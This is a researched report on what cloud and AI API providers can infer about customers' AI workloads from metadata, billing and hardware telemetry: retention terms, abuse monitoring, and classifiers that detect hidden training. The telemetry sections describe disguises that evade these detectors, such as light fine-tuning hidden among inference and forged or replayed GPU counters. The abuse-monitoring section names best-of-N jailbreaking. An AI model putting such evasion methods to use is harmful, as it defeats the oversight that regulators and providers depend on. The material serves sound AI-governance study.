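# What cloud and AI API providers can know about the risk of customers' AI workloads without reading content

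## What can a provider see, and what does it agree not to look at?

Much of the world's AI runs on computers owned by someone other than the people using it or the company whose product they are using. A company that wants to train a model, or build something on an existing one, commonly rents chips from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, or pays a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each request. These sellers are the providers. The customer is whoever holds the account, and the end users are the people who use the customer's product. End users usually have no relationship with the provider.

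Providers forbid customers and their end users from using their services to do harm, and they look for violations. They also sell to banks, hospitals and law firms that do not want a supplier reading their files, so they promise, in various wordings, not to look at content: prompts, outputs, files, training data and the weights (the internal numbers) of a customer's own models. That leaves metadata (facts about use, such as time, size, account and payment) and telemetry (readings of how the machines are running, such as power draw). How much a provider can learn about harm from these depends first on which records it holds and exactly what it has promised.

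### One request, from end user to provider

Suppose a firm sells a chatbot for tenants. A tenant types a question about a deposit into the firm's app, which sends it to the firm's server. The server adds standing instructions, the earlier conversation and perhaps a page of housing law. It then sends all of this to a provider through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The request includes a secret key that identifies the firm's account.

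The provider's software checks the key and runs the text through a model. Usually it also runs the text through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "violent" or "harmless". The software counts the tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), adds them to the firm's account and returns the answer to the firm's server, which passes it on to the tenant.

The provider doesn't need to know that the tenant exists. Requests come from the firm's server under the firm's key, so ten thousand tenants look much like one busy customer. The firm can optionally attach a label for each end user. Microsoft has a tool on Azure, its cloud, that lists potentially abusive users, but Microsoft says it relies on the user information that customers send with their calls. Without that information, the tool can't tell the firm's end users apart.

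### Rented chips, hosted models and model APIs

A customer can also rent chips and run its own software on them, in which case any prompts go to the customer's program and the provider never handles them one by one. The provider still has, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is probably enough to establish how much computing power a workload (the computing a customer runs) consumed and what type it was, for instance large-scale training or inference (using a finished model to produce outputs). According to the paper, a provider cannot currently check what data went into a training run, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

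In managed hosting, a cloud company runs a model, often one made by someone else, and bills for it by use. AWS sells this as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft as Foundry. Google's version was Vertex AI until April 2026, when it became the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *With Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google brings agentic development and control* (2026). The cloud company handles every prompt, and the model's maker may see none of them. On Bedrock, AWS copies the maker's software into accounts that the maker cannot enter, so makers have no access to Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts, according to AWS. On Foundry, Microsoft may give the maker customers' contact information and usage volume, but never their prompts and outputs, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*.

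What Microsoft can see depends heavily on how a customer uses a model from that catalogue. The customer can run the model on reserved virtual machines that the customer manages, call it through an API that Microsoft runs, or download it and run it elsewhere. In the last case, Microsoft has no records of the model's use after the download.

A model API is the same kind of service as managed hosting, except that the developer sells it directly, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (with its Gemini API) do. The developer then has both the request records and the deepest knowledge of what the model can do, whereas in managed hosting two companies each have one of these.

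There may be other companies between the provider and the end user. For example, a software maker might build a coding tool on Anthropic's model Claude and sell it to a bank, whose programmers are the end users. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page for its most capable models, some products built on Claude may extend a no-storage option to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Each company in the chain knows the next one along, but often nobody beyond it. If the tenants' chatbot used a model bought through a reseller, the provider's records would show only the reseller's name, with the chatbot's usage counted in the reseller's total.

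| Service | What the provider records to run and bill it | What it could read | What it cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Account holder, payment, chip type, number of chips, chip-hours, storage and network volume | Files and memory on its machines, unless encryption or special hardware prevents it | The purpose of the work; the customer's end users; without opening files, the training data and the model |
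| Managed hosting | Account holder, payment, model used; time, size, sending address and token count of each request | Prompts and outputs while the model processes them, and afterwards if it stores them | End users' identities, unless the customer sends them or they appear in the text; what anyone does with the answer |
| Model API | The same as for managed hosting | The same, plus files and conversations that the customer stores with the developer | The same as for managed hosting |
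| Any of these through a reseller | The reseller's account and its combined use | As above | Which of the reseller's customers made a request, unless the reseller passes that on |

Privacy options leave the second column almost unchanged. Google Cloud still records token counts and response times on projects where it stores no prompts for OpenAI's models, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. OpenAI has a separate class for such records, "system data", which covers account details, usage statistics, billing and support requests, as well as structured output schemas, the templates in which customers set the format of the answers they want. A schema with a field for "diagnosis" reveals a fair amount about the customer's business.

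### Four meanings of "we do not inspect your content"

In the strictest sense, not reading content means that the provider is technically unable to read it. This is rarer than the advertising suggests, because a hosted model needs the prompt in readable form to answer it. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds protects stored files, and confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator during processing, can protect data while it is being used. Usually, though, only the provider's staff are unable to read the text, and its software can still process it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Bedrock uses "zero operator access", but also lists the models for which AWS stores traffic and may read some of it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a planned option in which OpenAI stores content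 under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's employees have no copy of the keys, but its automated systems still examine the content for misuse.

More commonly, ordinary cloud providers can read customers' data but their own rules and contracts forbid it, so customers rely on those commitments and on audits. Microsoft's *Access your data on your terms* (July 2024 wording) describes the usual arrangement, in which engineers have no default access to customer data, get access only when necessary and under management oversight, and leave a log entry that auditors can check.

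A third possibility is that software scans the content without storing it. On Azure, Microsoft's systems check prompts and outputs as they pass through. If a customer's traffic looks suspicious, an AI model may review a sample, and Microsoft states that this automated review doesn't store the prompts or outputs. A provider can therefore scan all of its customers' content and still truthfully tell them that it stores none of it.

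The weakness of this kind of software is that it judges each request more or less by itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Any single variation may look like a clumsy question. Anthropic says espionage and extortion campaigns are similar and can be detected only when classifiers look across many requests. OpenAI concedes the same weakness in a document written to advertise *not* storing content. That is better evidence that the problem is real than Anthropic's account, which Anthropic wrote while defending an unpopular storage rule. Neither company gives figures for how much more misuse it catches by looking across requests.

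Finally, a provider may store content and let staff read it only when software has flagged it. Anthropic does this for its most capable models. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. After a flag, a small set of approved reviewers can open them, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

Unless a provider is technically unable to read content, even with software, "we do not look" means that people do not look, or seldom do. This matters when deciding which signals avoid content. A classifier may read every prompt but report only a label, such as "fraud, medium severity". A monthly count of these labels is an aggregate signal, meaning a statistic over many requests that shows no single one, but it still depends on reading every prompt. OpenAI's terms describe classifier outputs as "metadata derived from" customer content, which is about right. A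 bill is different because the provider could prepare it without knowing what the text was about.

### What the providers' terms allow

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. For most of the services here, customers have to request it as an exception. The comparison below is based on the companies' own pages, as of the dates in parentheses: Microsoft's for Azure (May 1, 2026); AWS's for Bedrock (November 4); Google's *Abuse monitoring* for the Gemini API (February 13); Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* for the former Vertex AI (November 23); OpenAI's (November 6); and Anthropic's (November 24).

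| Service | Content stored by default | Automated scanning | Reading by staff | Exemptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure OpenAI | Samples of suspicious traffic, for human reviewers; no period given | Yes, in real time, plus scoring of patterns of use | Flagged content or suspicious patterns, where automated review falls short | "Modified abuse monitoring": no storage and no staff review, but scanning may continue |
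| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model: nothing for Claude Opus 4.8; flagged traffic up to 30 days for OpenAI's closed models; all traffic up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Yes | Flagged Fable traffic; suspected child abuse images | ZDR on request, by account and by model |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs for 55 days | Yes | Flagged content | None listed |
| Google Cloud (formerly Vertex AI) | Flagged prompts up to 90 days for most Google models; all traffic up to 30 days for Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's flagship models | Yes | Flagged prompts | Customers with a negotiated master agreement, for Google's models; ZDR by approval for some others |
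| OpenAI API | Abuse logs up to 30 days, which may include prompts and responses | Yes | Not ruled out for logged content | Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, both by approval |
| Anthropic API | At least 30 days for the most capable models; by agreement for the rest | Yes, on all traffic | Flagged content, approved reviewers only | Temporary ZDR for eligible customers |

Providers all scan traffic, but their storage rules differ, and during 2026 those rules came to depend more on the model than on the company selling access to it. The version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* online in early June still said that detection was fully automated, that no human reviewed prompts or outputs, and that Bedrock did not store them. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, the wording that allows 30 days of storage dates from AWS's service terms of June 1.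 On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and began to require that traffic to its strongest models be stored for 30 days, whichever cloud sells them.

AWS's *Data retention*, as of October 23, describes a Bedrock setting that runs from "none" through "default" to "aws_review", which lets AWS staff read stored content. A customer set to "none" can use Claude Opus 4.8, and AWS stores nothing. If the same customer calls Fable 5, Bedrock returns an error until the customer raises the setting. Raising it does not expose the customer's Opus traffic, because Opus can be used with zero storage and AWS applies the rule to each model separately.

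Google Cloud similarly says it leaves prompt logging off by default for partner companies' models and open models, but logs everything for the models it designates "Advanced AI", which include all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. Google has separate rules for a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon that has looser limits on hacking-related work. It may log that version's prompts and responses inside the customer's own cloud environment for up to 30 days. Google's software turns them into "anonymized shingles", short overlapping fragments of text that let it compare requests for similarity, and analyses patterns of use.

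The published pages sometimes conflict. Google Cloud tells customers who use Fable 5 on its platform that they must enable sharing of the stored data with Anthropic. A month earlier, Anthropic told the same customers that the data stays in Google's cloud. One of the pages may be out of date, but a customer reading both could not tell who holds a copy of its prompts.

Microsoft describes its monitoring in more detail than any other provider. In its 2025 description of Azure, classifiers first label the text of each prompt and output by type and severity of harm. A second system then scores the customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is rising, and whether repeated attempts to get round the safeguards suggest intent. Flagged material may go to an AI reviewer, and to a Microsoft employee if the AI reviewer is not confident enough. Microsoft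 emails the customer only after these steps, and usually gives them a chance to explain. Microsoft has slightly widened the grounds on which an employee may open a prompt. The 2024 version of *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* allowed this only for data that the system had flagged, and the current version also allows it for prompts that form part of a potentially abusive pattern.

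Customers who obtain modified abuse monitoring are exempt from the storage and human review, which Microsoft acknowledges may make detection less accurate. If the automated checks find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account or ask the customer to turn human review back on to avoid later restrictions.

These exemptions depend more on the size and type of a customer's contract than on the harm the customer might do. Under its access rules of June 2026, Microsoft offers modified monitoring only to customers who have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme. Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging on most of its own models, but not those who accepted the online terms. So a provider is likely to have the least stored content on the accounts with the most traffic. This is partly sensible, because an account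 manager knows a large bank far better than anyone could from a form and a credit card. It works less well when the large customer is a software company with a million end users, whom the account manager does not know.

ZDR has several exceptions. OpenAI's version excludes some services, including file storage, fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own examples) and batch processing. The company's chips may hold encrypted working data from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. Even under ZDR, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for a person to check. It can also withdraw ZDR for a given model from a given customer, with written notice, if it judges this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store whatever its classifiers flag and have staff read it, an arrangement it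 calls Safety Retention. Customers with ZDR are responsible for making sure that their own users follow OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI's staff cannot read the prompts to check how well they do this.

Banks and other regulated businesses objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI both looked for a compromise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or is encrypted under the customer's keys, while OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can share more with OpenAI to appeal.

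Anthropic responded within two weeks with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic held in the customer's own cloud account and send any flags to the customer's staff for review. Until the safeguards are ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their internal business applications; on Bedrock, they can do so until December 31, 2026. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check all of that traffic.

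### Why a record of use is not a record of harm

Downstream risk is the expected harm from what customers and their end users do with a service, with the likelihood of each kind of harm weighted by how bad it would be. This is different from three things that providers are much better placed to know. A provider can find out who a customer is by checking its identity and ownership (a know-your-customer check). It knows how much the customer uses because it bills for that use. It may also be able to work out what kind of computation is running. Any resulting harm usually happens later and somewhere else.

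Suppose use of the tenants' chatbot triples in a week. The university term may have started, and students are asking about their contracts. A thief may be using the firm's stolen API key to run other traffic on its account, a form of abuse that Anthropic describes as hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Or a few end users may be using the chatbot to write convincing fake letters from landlords demanding a second deposit. The bill could be the same in each case. Even request times and sizes might not distinguish the students from the fraudsters, since both groups would send short questions and receive letters.

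Reading the content would tell a provider more about the risk, but wouldn't settle the question. A fake letter in a log might be a fraudster's draft or an example for a leaflet warning tenants about fraud. The loss happens when somebody receives the letter and pays, and the provider has no record of that. An account with little usage isn't necessarily safe either, because a single request for help with a serious crime costs no more than a request for a recipe.

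Microsoft faced this gap in 2025, when employees and the public asked whether the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company knew the customer, Israel's Ministry of Defense, and knew what it supplied, which included cloud services and AI language translation. It interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to help. Microsoft (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds. The finding therefore covers only what Microsoft could see, and much of the relevant activity, if there was any, could have happened elsewhere. In August 2025 Microsoft opened a second review because *The Guardian* had reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store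 recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance.

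## Can billing and hardware data show what kind of AI work is running?

A provider that hosts a model knows what kind of computing each customer is using, because customers order inference or fine-tuning by name. A provider that rents out chips has to work this out, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed doing so from records the provider already holds. They had interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and learned that providers often collect readings from single machines and clusters (groups of linked machines) to make their services run better.

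Heim and colleagues focused on very large training runs because a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report them. The bill alone can help a provider identify such runs by letting it estimate the total number of calculations. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the top speed of each, the time rented, and the share of top speed that the customer probably reaches. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each runs at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total is about 10²⁵ calculations. This is roughly the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities".

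This figure is a ceiling. The customer may have spent it on one big model, fifty small ones or a month of answering questions. To tell these apart, the provider needs readings from the machines. Heim and colleagues list what each kind of record could indicate and how easily a customer could distort it:

| Record | What it could indicate | Can the customer distort it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips ordered and hours used | The most computing the customer can have done; whether large-scale training was possible | Hardly at all |
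| Power draw | How hard the chips work; over time, perhaps training or inference | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines work on the same job, and in what pattern | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
| Activity of chips and their memory | Steady activity suggests training, variable activity suggests inference | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
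| Calculations by numerical precision | Low precision suggests AI rather than scientific computing | Yes, at a moderate cost; providers rarely collect this for a single customer |

They expected a large training run to stand out because tens of thousands of chips would work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet.

The evidence for this was thin at the time. Classifiers built on data from a computing cluster at MIT had reached 95% accuracy on AI workloads of ten different designs. But researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and no one tried to disguise them. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator. Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still rated the method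 as ready only for use with cooperative customers, because no one had systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work; such a test appeared in June 2026.

### Why training looks different from inference

A language model predicts the next token by passing tokens through layers of weights, which is called the forward pass. Inference consists only of forward passes. In training, the software also compares the prediction with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which is called the backward pass. It then updates the weights and repeats the process with new text.

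The forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion calculations per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because at each layer the software has to calculate both how the layer's weights should change and what error to pass back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 42 billion calculations per token, compared with about 14 billion for inference.

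*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) concludes that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A customer can spread this energy use over a longer time or train less, but can't avoid it, because updating the model's weights requires a backward pass.

The factor of three doesn't give a provider a simple test, though. On rented chips the provider sees the power draw but not the tokens, and a chip that processes three times as much text in inference may draw as much power as one in training. The factor also assumes that arithmetic limits the chip's speed. When a model writes an answer, it has to fetch its weights from memory for each token, so the energy per token can be much higher than the arithmetic suggests.

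Rahman and Tajdari checked whether a fixed rule could work on one type of chip, NVIDIA's H100. They looked at arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte fetched from memory, in 286 set-ups that involved no training. In 101 of them (35%), the intensity fell in the range typical of training.

Different kinds of AI work do differ in the rhythm of their hardware activity. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power draw briefly dips. When several chips train one model, they also have to exchange results as they work.

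### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA's chips supply through standard monitoring software: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Collecting them had no measurable effect on speed. The readings contain no text or weights, but physical signals like these can still reveal private details.

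The researchers recorded all nine once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. The GPUs ranged from a laptop chip to the B200, which is used in data centres. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

Their software cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, spread, and how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest, which combined the answers of 400 decision trees, then classified each window as training or something else. On runs it had not learned from, it was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

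When the researchers left a whole type of undisguised workload out of training, rather than single runs, the classifier's accuracy on that type was 97.6%. When they left out one GPU model, accuracy on undisguised work running on that model stayed above 99%, so a provider may not have to build a new classifier for every new chip. This worked only because the classifier had been trained on a variety of chips. Classifiers trained on a single consumer chip often got fewer than half of the data-centre cases right.

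At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a chip that does nothing but inference would produce about 88 false flags a day across 2,880 of these windows. A provider would have to wait for repeated flags or require a higher probability before acting, and either would make short or faint training runs harder to detect. If few customers do what the provider is looking for, a larger share of the flags would be false.

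The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs, using 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retraining the classifier after each round. Some disguises changed how busy the chip appeared, some imitated other kinds of work, and some mixed training with inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised runs did badly and missed one family completely. After it was trained on examples of a family, it detected that family every time.

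A real evader would try something new, so it is more useful to test the classifier on families of disguised training it has not seen. When each family was held back in turn, the classifier recognised 92.2% of disguised training on average, but the results for single families ranged from 100% down to 42.6%. The lowest result was for a light form of fine-tuning, which changes few weights, hidden in a lot of other work by an attacker who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari treat such an attacker as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing a regulator's detector. But they have released their classifier, so every customer of a provider that used it as published could have a copy.

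Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier recognised at least 99.6% of it, even under disguises it had not been trained on. This is encouraging because big models need many chips. But the largest set-up had eight chips in one machine, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands. The recordings also don't include inference for many users at once, which is the routine work of a firm like the one behind the tenants' chatbot. A provider would want to measure false alarms on its own customers' work before relying on the 3.06% figure.

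For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, the researchers also measured power at the wall socket. During some disguises, the parts of the computer other than the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's readings did not include this extra power because the extra work ran on the computer's main processor.

### When a provider or regulator cannot trust the readings

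These results hold only if the readings are genuine. That is a fair assumption for most rentals, because the provider controls the software beneath the customer's and the customer can't alter it. But some customers rent "bare metal", a whole machine on which they run all the software themselves. Heim and colleagues consider readings from inside such machines difficult to collect. A government checking on a provider has a similar problem, because whoever controls the machine can send invented readings or replay old ones from harmless work.

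*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. Ansari points out that chip makers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering.

Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs three protections against such an operator. The monitoring program must read the values from a source that the operator can't alter. The chip must sign the readings with a key held in its hardware and include a fresh number each time, so that the operator can't replay old ones. And the machine must prove that it is running the right monitoring program with the right classifier, since an operator could otherwise install a classifier that labels everything as inference. Ansari cites an estimate that governance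 features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

An external sensor does not rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, a more recent NVIDIA chip, and made five-second recordings at about 10 million samples a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. Labeling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate. The random forest's accuracy was still about 95% at 1/256 of the original sampling rate.

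They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, depending on the disguise and the model, so a customer would have to pay for about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours to do the same training. The added cost is a serious deterrent for a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, but a weak one for a small fine-tuning job.

When tested on each of four disguises it had not seen before, the detector recognised at least 99% of training for three of them. For the fourth, again light fine-tuning hidden among inference, it recognised between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during the weight update raised this to at least 98%. But the researchers wrote that rule with this disguise in mind, so the improvement is weak evidence that the detector would catch a new one.

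Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings also contain only models reading text, not writing it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and tested them on recordings of a much smaller model running on the same type of chip. The classifier that had been hardened against disguises mislabelled every window in which the model was reading prompts as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed one hidden training run. Kimpson's set-up differed from the original in model size and in how it sampled the current, and a provider's machines would differ from both.

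Kimpson's own method checks whether the chip is doing what its operator has declared, rather than looking for training specifically. The detector learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags whatever differs from them. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson inserted between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour.

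The detector's main weakness is its set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so the failure was easy to notice. In another test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed the best-hidden training run completely, and no alarm revealed the problem.

A cloud provider that used this method would have to record every kind of work a customer might run, and an alarm would show only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. The method might suit a treaty, or a data centre with a narrow licence. A start-up that changes its software every week would probably set off the alarm all the time.

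Monfared and colleagues try to detect other work on a chip without relying on trusted readings or a sensor. A verifier sends the chip puzzles and times the answers, which take longer if the chip is busy with something else. In one version, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data that the chip needs for its answers, then sends puzzles at unpredictable moments. If another program has pushed that data into the computer's slower main memory, the answer arrives late. In their test, the delay was more than a third of a second.

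This test can show that someone is using the chip heavily, but not whether they are using it for training, and the researchers report no error rates. The test data also takes up most of the chip's memory, which few paying customers would accept.

An observer outside the building has even less information. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and a load of that size does not by itself identify an AI site. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) therefore ask the simpler question of how much hidden computing of any type is consistent with a given power record. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), they look for training in the power draw of whole data centres, so far only in simulation.

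### What the type of work leaves out

Researchers were looking for hidden cryptocurrency mining before anyone tested for hidden training. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal and colleagues (2019) used similar classifiers on hardware performance counters, which count low-level events inside a processor. They expected that miners could avoid detection by limiting their mining, but would then earn less. Disguising training has a similar drawback, because it makes the training run more slowly.

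A provider that finds someone secretly mining on another person's machine has found the harm, because the miner is stealing computing power. Training a model, however, is an ordinary reason to rent chips, so detecting it gives the provider at most a reason to ask the customer a question.

Finer categories would help a little. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, a system Xu and colleagues published in 2026, distinguishes families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. It reads 24 counters through a debugging tool, which adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, so a provider could not run WAVE continuously on customers' work.

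Even a provider that knew which model was running would not know what it was for. Suppose two customers fine-tune the same model on the same number of chips, one with guides to housing law and the other with transcripts of successful frauds. If the texts are of similar length, the chips do nearly the same calculations and draw nearly the same power. The rescinded US order had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. According to Heim and colleagues, hardware readings could not identify these models.

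The type of work matters most when a rule or contract depends on it, for instance if a customer has declared that it only runs inference but is training a large model. It also matters if a customer splits a training run between providers, since each provider would have to recognise its own part. Detecting training gives an early warning, because nobody can misuse a model before it is trained.

But much downstream harm arises in inference, and the label "inference" applies whether the tenants' chatbot is giving honest advice or writing fake letters from landlords. For this part of the risk, hardware readings mainly show the provider how much inference a customer is running. Heim and colleagues note that the computing power a customer uses for inference reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast, which they think could be related to risk if the model is capable enough to do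 harm.

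## Do usage patterns reveal harm, or only scale?

A provider that runs a model for its customers has more detailed records than one that rents out chips, because it logs each request. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposes that providers search these records for misuse indicators, meaning patterns in a customer's use that warrant a closer look.

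The paper covered the AI services of its time. These were ready-made models for tasks such as recognising faces, labelling objects in pictures and translating text, and anyone could start using them in a few clicks. One customer might use an object-recognition service to run a warehouse while another used it for video surveillance, and the provider had no routine way of telling the two uses apart.

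### From billing records to misuse indicators

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charged for image analysis per image or per operation, so they already counted each customer's use. Javadi and colleagues outline a system that sends this data, along with anything else the provider chooses to record, to a "misuse detector". The detector checks each customer's use against indicators of misuse and alerts the provider to any match. Someone then has to investigate, because a pattern can suggest misuse but seldom proves it.

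The raw data of a transaction include metadata (start time, network address, size of the input, computing resources used), the request (such as a photograph), and the response (such as the faces the model found). Processing a request also creates by-products. A face-recognition service, for example, turns each face into an encoding, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. The provider can derive further data from all of these, such as a statistical profile of a customer's normal use. Such a profile avoids content if it is built from request times, but not if it is built from face encodings.

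The first five indicators below are the paper's own examples for face and object recognition. The last two apply to any service.

| Indicator | What it might suggest | What the provider needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High rate of requests to a face service | Mass surveillance | Metadata only |
| Many faces in one image or video | Surveillance of crowds | Content: the number of faces in each response |
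| Many different faces over time | Mass surveillance | Content: counts of matched faces, or the encodings |
| Many searches for the same person | Tracking of an individual | Content: records of inputs or results |
| Detection of listed objects, such as placards | Screening of protests | Content: the labels in the responses |
| Sharp change from the customer's own past use | Misuse of a kind nobody foresaw | Metadata, if the change is in volume, timing or choice of services |
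| Use unlike that of other customers | Misuse of a kind nobody foresaw | Metadata, for the same kinds of difference |

The indicators that need only metadata are the vaguest. A high request rate shows that a customer is processing a lot of faces, but the provider has to compare the faces to learn whether the customer is following one particular person.

Software can do some of that comparing. In *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (2021), Javadi, Norval and colleagues grouped similar face encodings and counted the groups, each of which should correspond to one person. They found this a promising way to estimate how many different people's faces a customer had processed. The provider's staff would need to see only the total, but the software would have to compare many people's biometric data to produce it.

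Two providers already had limits that resembled these indicators. Microsoft capped the rate of requests to its face service, and Amazon's service detected at most 100 faces per image, although Javadi and colleagues could not tell whether Amazon set this limit because of concerns about surveillance. A provider can enforce a cap without investigating customers, but the cap restricts lawful and abusive customers alike.

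### Known patterns and unusual customers

An indicator such as "many searches for the same person" works only for misuse that someone has already thought of. The 2021 study calls this approach trait-based. In the alternative, discovery-based approach, software looks for customers with unusual usage, and people then try to find out why it is unusual.

A provider can compare a customer's current usage with its past usage. For example, the customer may have begun to call a face-recognition service far more often, or to combine it with services it had never used. Network security uses a similar method, since a change in traffic can mean that someone has broken in. The method suits detecting stolen API keys, because a thief's traffic will probably differ from the owner's. But it misses a customer that has done harm since it opened its account, because there is no earlier harmless usage to compare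 against.

Comparing customers with each other could catch that one, as long as most of the others behave well. Javadi and colleagues explicitly assume that they do, reasoning that customers are organisations with responsibilities. But common forms of misuse look normal, and many unusual customers are innocent. The result also depends on which comparison group the provider picks. The firm with the tenants' chatbot might stand out among banks but look ordinary among legal-advice services. The Alan Turing Institute's guide to the technique, *API Usage Pattern Monitoring*, warns that a baseline of normal use may not capture the legitimate variety among users, and that skilled attackers can blend in.

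The Cambridge researchers also tried clustering customers by usage patterns, and reported that this can separate common behaviour from outliers. That is a useful first step, but it does not show that the outliers did anything wrong. Testing that requires records of customers known to have caused harm. *Usage Pattern Monitoring for the misuse of 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, 2020) identifies the lack of real-world data as a challenge, and the team was looking for other datasets that resembled requests to an AI service and its responses.

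### The same traffic from a lawful and an abusive customer

One use of face recognition shows how weak the link between usage patterns and harm can be. According to the New Statesman, journalists at the *New York Times* collected a day's footage from a public camera on the roof of a Manhattan restaurant. They ran 2,750 images from it through Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, and for about $60 identified large numbers of people without their knowledge or consent.

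The journalists wanted to see what the technology made possible. A stalker or a secret police force could have sent the same pictures at the same times and paid the same $60. Neither the metadata nor the content would distinguish them from the journalists, since the photographs don't show what the customer will do with the names. The volume was also so small that an indicator based on high request rates would probably miss this customer, while flagging a photo app that sorts millions of holiday pictures.

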